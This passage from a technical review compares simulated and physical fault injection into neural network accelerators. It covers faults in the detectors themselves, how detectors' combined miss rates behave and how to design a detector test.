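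However, that agreement is between two simulators. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) point out that architecture-level simulators of this kind leave out pipeline registers and control signals. Their own tool simulates the registers of a systolic array in detail and runs the rest of the network as ordinary software. They used it to inject faults into ten image classifiers that use 8-bit numbers on an 8 × 8 array.

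Flips in software variables changed the top answer in 2.98% of cases on average, compared with 0.55% for flips in the simulated registers. For DeiT-T, a small transformer, software flips overstated the risk about elevenfold. One reason is that some hardware faults have no effect, such as a wrong weight in a register while the unit multiplies it by zero.

The neutron experiments suggest the opposite. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also used software to inject faults into YOLOv3, a later version of the same object detector. Besides flipping single bits, they replaced results with random numbers or zeros, sometimes in all 32 threads that a GPU runs together. A mixture of these faults produced harmful errors at close to the rate measured in the neutron beam. Single-bit flips alone gave a lower rate than the mixture, by a factor of 3.53 with 16-bit numbers and 8.66 with 32-bit numbers.

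The match with the beam results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers injected faults only on images that had already produced harmful errors in the beam. The large difference between single flips and the mixture is more convincing, because both used the same images.

The two results are compatible. A simulated flip in a software variable may affect more calculations than a real flip in a hardware register, in which case the simulation is too severe. But the simulation is too mild if the real fault hits a scheduling circuit and corrupts dozens of results at once. The experiments also used very different hardware, an 8-bit array and a floating-point GPU, so there is no single correction factor for simulated flips.

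#### The pattern matters more than the error rate

These comparisons measured how often a fault changes the answer, but a detector's coverage depends more on the pattern of wrong values. In the beam, most corrupted matrix products had more than one wrong element, and some had a whole rectangle of them. Single-bit injections into matrix products always produced exactly one wrong element.

Testing with only single-bit flips could miss a serious weakness in a checksum that corrects errors. The method in *V-ABFT* assumes at most one wrong result per row, so it could correct every fault in such a test and then fail on a rectangle of wrong results, which can put several in the same row.

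Faults in control signals produce error patterns that are hard to reproduce by flipping bits in software. In the array that Tonetto and colleagues simulated, each unit has a control bit that makes it replace its own sum with the one from the unit above. The bit should stay at 0 during a calculation. If a fault sets it to 1, the unit overwrites its sum and passes the wrong bit down, so every unit below it in the column also overwrites its sum.

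#### Simulations against real glitches

Comparisons with actual attacks are rarer. The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the robustness of neural networks in the presence of fault injection* (Alkema, 2024) applied clock glitches to a microcontroller running a small network that reads handwritten digits. Alkema then tried to reproduce the results by skipping instructions in a debugger, but no skip gave the same output as a successful glitch.

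The glitches had varied effects inside the network, including reversed signs, infinities, NaN and values wrong by a power of two. In one case, an output score jumped from about 3 to more than 131,000. Some of these effects might come from half-finished arithmetic rather than skipped instructions. But Alkema could not determine which instruction each glitch had hit, and the debugger could not run during a glitch. He may therefore have simulated the right kind of fault at the wrong instruction.

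Gaine and colleagues had more success with simulated skips, although these missed an effect that pulses caused. Testing with simulated skips is therefore a reasonable start, but it would leave out some of the faults that real equipment produces.

Physical methods also differ from one another in the failures they cause. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* cites a comparison by Hou and colleagues in which several ways of injecting faults into small neural network devices produced overlapping but distinct distributions of failures. This is a problem for fault models like the one in *AFarePart*, which treats pulses as a way to flip specific bits in memory.

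### Faults in the detector itself

A fault can also damage the detector. *Silent Blindness*, the 2026 study of hardware malware detectors mentioned earlier, examines this in detail. Its detectors are small classifiers that use counts of processor events to identify malicious programs, not hardware faults.

The researchers simulated two kinds of fault, one that permanently fixes a decision and one that flips a bit in a stored parameter. They called a fault critical if it lowered the share of malware caught by at least five percentage points. Across 128 designs, an average of 5.7% of faults in decision trees were critical, compared with 14.3% in detectors based on weighted sums. Weighted-sum detectors rely on a few numbers, so a fault in any one of those numbers can make the detector miss much more malware.

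Some individual faults did much more damage than the average. In one decision tree, only 3.9% of faults were critical, but the worst one reduced the share of malware caught from 97.0% to 36.9%. The researchers calculated that protecting 16 of the tree's 115 parts would limit the largest loss to 3.3 percentage points, if the protection corrected every fault in those parts. They chose those parts to limit the damage from the worst fault, and minimising the average damage would lead to a different choice.

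About 70% of faults in the trees changed the share of malware caught and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points each, though they could still change individual decisions. Watching the alarm rate would not reveal such a fault. The researchers estimate that an operator would need more than 70,000 programs already labelled as malicious or harmless to notice a shift that small.

The study used simulated models rather than physical faults, and its percentages do not apply to checksums or voltage sensors. *BARE-AI* may be a closer match, because it also relies on performance monitors. But any detector has parts that a fault could disable. If a checksum flags 99.9% of corrupted weights, but 5% of the pulses that corrupt weights also force its alarm signal to zero, its coverage falls to about 94.9%.

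In the malware study, detectors that took an equal vote among ten classifiers had fewer critical faults than a single classifier in 26 of 27 comparisons. Unequal votes worked less well, because a fault in a classifier with a large share of the vote could still change the result. An accelerator could likewise use several comparison circuits as a partial remedy, as long as their alarms do not all pass through the same vulnerable circuit.

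### Combined miss rates

Using two detectors together seems to make a miss very unlikely. If each misses 1% of faults, multiplying the rates suggests that both miss only 0.01%. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\text{ misses}) \times P(B\text{ misses} \mid A\text{ misses})$$

The last term is the chance that B misses a fault that A has missed. It equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the misses are independent.

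Suppose an accelerator has a voltage sensor and an arithmetic checksum, and 99% of pulses are broad enough that each detector misses 0.1% of the resulting faults. The other 1% are very local and change an activation between checksums, and each detector misses 90% of those faults. Even if the two detectors' misses are independent within each group of pulses, they are not independent across all pulses.

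| Detectors and faults | Each detector misses | Product of the miss rates | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent misses | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Sensor and arithmetic checksum, with 1% difficult pulses | 1% | 0.01% | 0.81% |
| Sensor and weight checksum, with half weight flips and half clock glitches | 50.05% | 25% | 0.1% |

In the second row, the share of faults that both detectors miss is about 80 times the product of their individual miss rates. An attacker who used only the difficult pulses would escape both detectors 81% of the time.

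The product can also be too pessimistic. In the third row, the sensor misses every weight flip and 0.1% of clock glitches, while the weight checksum misses every clock glitch and 0.1% of weight flips. Each detector performs poorly on average, but together they miss only 0.1% of faults. Detectors that check different things are therefore more useful together than would be expected from their separate averages.

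A single pulse can defeat both detectors if they share a vulnerable part. Suppose they store their alarms in the same register, and a pulse clears that register with probability $s$. If the detectors' own misses, $m_A$ and $m_B$, are independent of each other and of this failure, the combined miss rate is

$$P(\text{no alarm}) = s + (1-s)\,m_A\,m_B$$

With $s$ at 1% and both miss rates at 0.1%, the result is just over 1%. Nearly all of it comes from the shared register, so a third detector connected to the same register would hardly help. The dual-purpose cipher in Maji and colleagues' chip is an obvious case to test.

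To measure the combined miss rate of two detectors, researchers need to run both on the same faults and count how often neither raises an alarm. They cannot work out this rate from two separate papers.

### Designing a broader test

A test meant to cover several attacks needs a separate result for each class of fault. Much of it could use existing methods.

| Fault class | How to produce it in a test | Weakness it could reveal |
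| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen bit flips | Search for damaging bits in both weights and biases | A check that covers only some parameters |
| Large memory corruption | Replay recorded memory contents from pulse experiments | Repeated bytes that match a valid checksum |
| Wrong or repeated products | Override multiplier outputs in an FPGA copy of the accelerator | A check that covers only stored data |
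| Control faults | Change control signals in a register-level simulation | Correct arithmetic on the wrong data |
| Voltage and clock glitches | Apply real glitches at several strengths | A sensor that trips later than the logic fails |
| Local and broad pulses | Use real pulses with at least two coil sizes | Places that no sensor covers |

Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025) built a tool for the third class, described in *FPGA-Based Emulation and Fault Injection for CNN Inference Accelerators*. They put a version of Nvidia's open-source accelerator design on an FPGA and added circuits that can replace the output of any of its 64 multipliers with a constant. They did not test a detector, and constants imitate late carries and repeated results poorly. But the source code is open, so testers could add a mode that returns the multiplier's previous product.

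Testing speed matters because few faults change the network's answer. Tonetto and colleagues found that only 0.55% did. To support a claim of at least 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, a detector must catch about 3,000 of these faults without missing any. At that rate, the test would take about 545,000 injected faults. The FPGA accelerator processes 217 images per second, so it could run that many in about 42 minutes with one fault per image.

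#### Choosing faults to inject

Careful sampling can reduce the work further. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, group a network's floating-point values into ranges that respond similarly to a bit flip. For each range $k$, the number of injections is proportional to

$$n_k \propto W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

where $W_k$ is how often values in that range occur and $r_k$ is a risk score between 0 and 1. This needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier sampling method. The researchers used single-bit flips and did not try to establish how realistic those are.

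The formula is designed to estimate an average failure rate, so it needs changes before anyone uses it to test security. It assigns few injections to rare values, even though an attacker might choose those. It also assigns few to values with a risk close to 1, because their outcome is easy to predict. If two ranges occur equally often, one with a risk of 0.99 gets a fifth as many injections as one with a risk of 0.5. A detector test should set a minimum number of injections for every range an attacker could target.

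#### Coil size and timing

The choice of coil can change a detector's measured coverage. On the Neural Compute Stick 2, a wide coil caused lasting silent collapses only at low strength. At higher strength it caused only crashes, which a simple timer catches. A test that used only the wide coil at high strength would make the timer look like a perfect detector, but the timer cannot detect the silent faults that a smaller coil caused in the main tests.

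Testers should also inject faults at different times: before a check, just after it, during the arithmetic and while the device is idle. They should account for temperature too. In early trials on the stick, overheating lowered the clock speed and made the fault rate vary, so the researchers added a fan. A tester could control temperature the same way for the main results, then repeat some trials on a hot device.

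#### Attackers who know the detector

An informed attacker would look for faults that change the network's output without raising an alarm. For bit flips, the tester can run the detector as part of the search and reject any combination it flags. For glitches and pulses, the tester can search on one device with its alarms visible, then try the most promising settings on a second device, since individual chips vary.

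Trials from the search should not count toward coverage, because the search is designed to concentrate on settings that cause faults. Kučerák and colleagues measured fault rates in separate trials with the settings fixed.

#### False alarms, crashes and silent corruption

To measure false alarms, the tester also needs to run the same workload without injecting faults, for about as long as the main test. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. At one false alarm per 100,000 images, a camera that classifies ten images a second would raise between eight and nine a day. The tester needs to count alarms about harmless faults separately.

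Results should always include crashes. Of the 256 pulses that hit the stick during inference with VGG-11, 89 caused a silent change in accuracy and 103 caused device failure. The silent-corruption rate is 35% across all pulses, but 58% if the device failures are left out.

Counting crashes and silent errors together can hide a detector's effect. In the neutron experiments, error correction reduced silent errors but increased crashes and other reported failures by up to 30%, partly because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits in one word. A combined total would understate how well it reduced silent errors, but counting only silent errors would leave out the extra interruptions, which could matter a great deal in a moving car.
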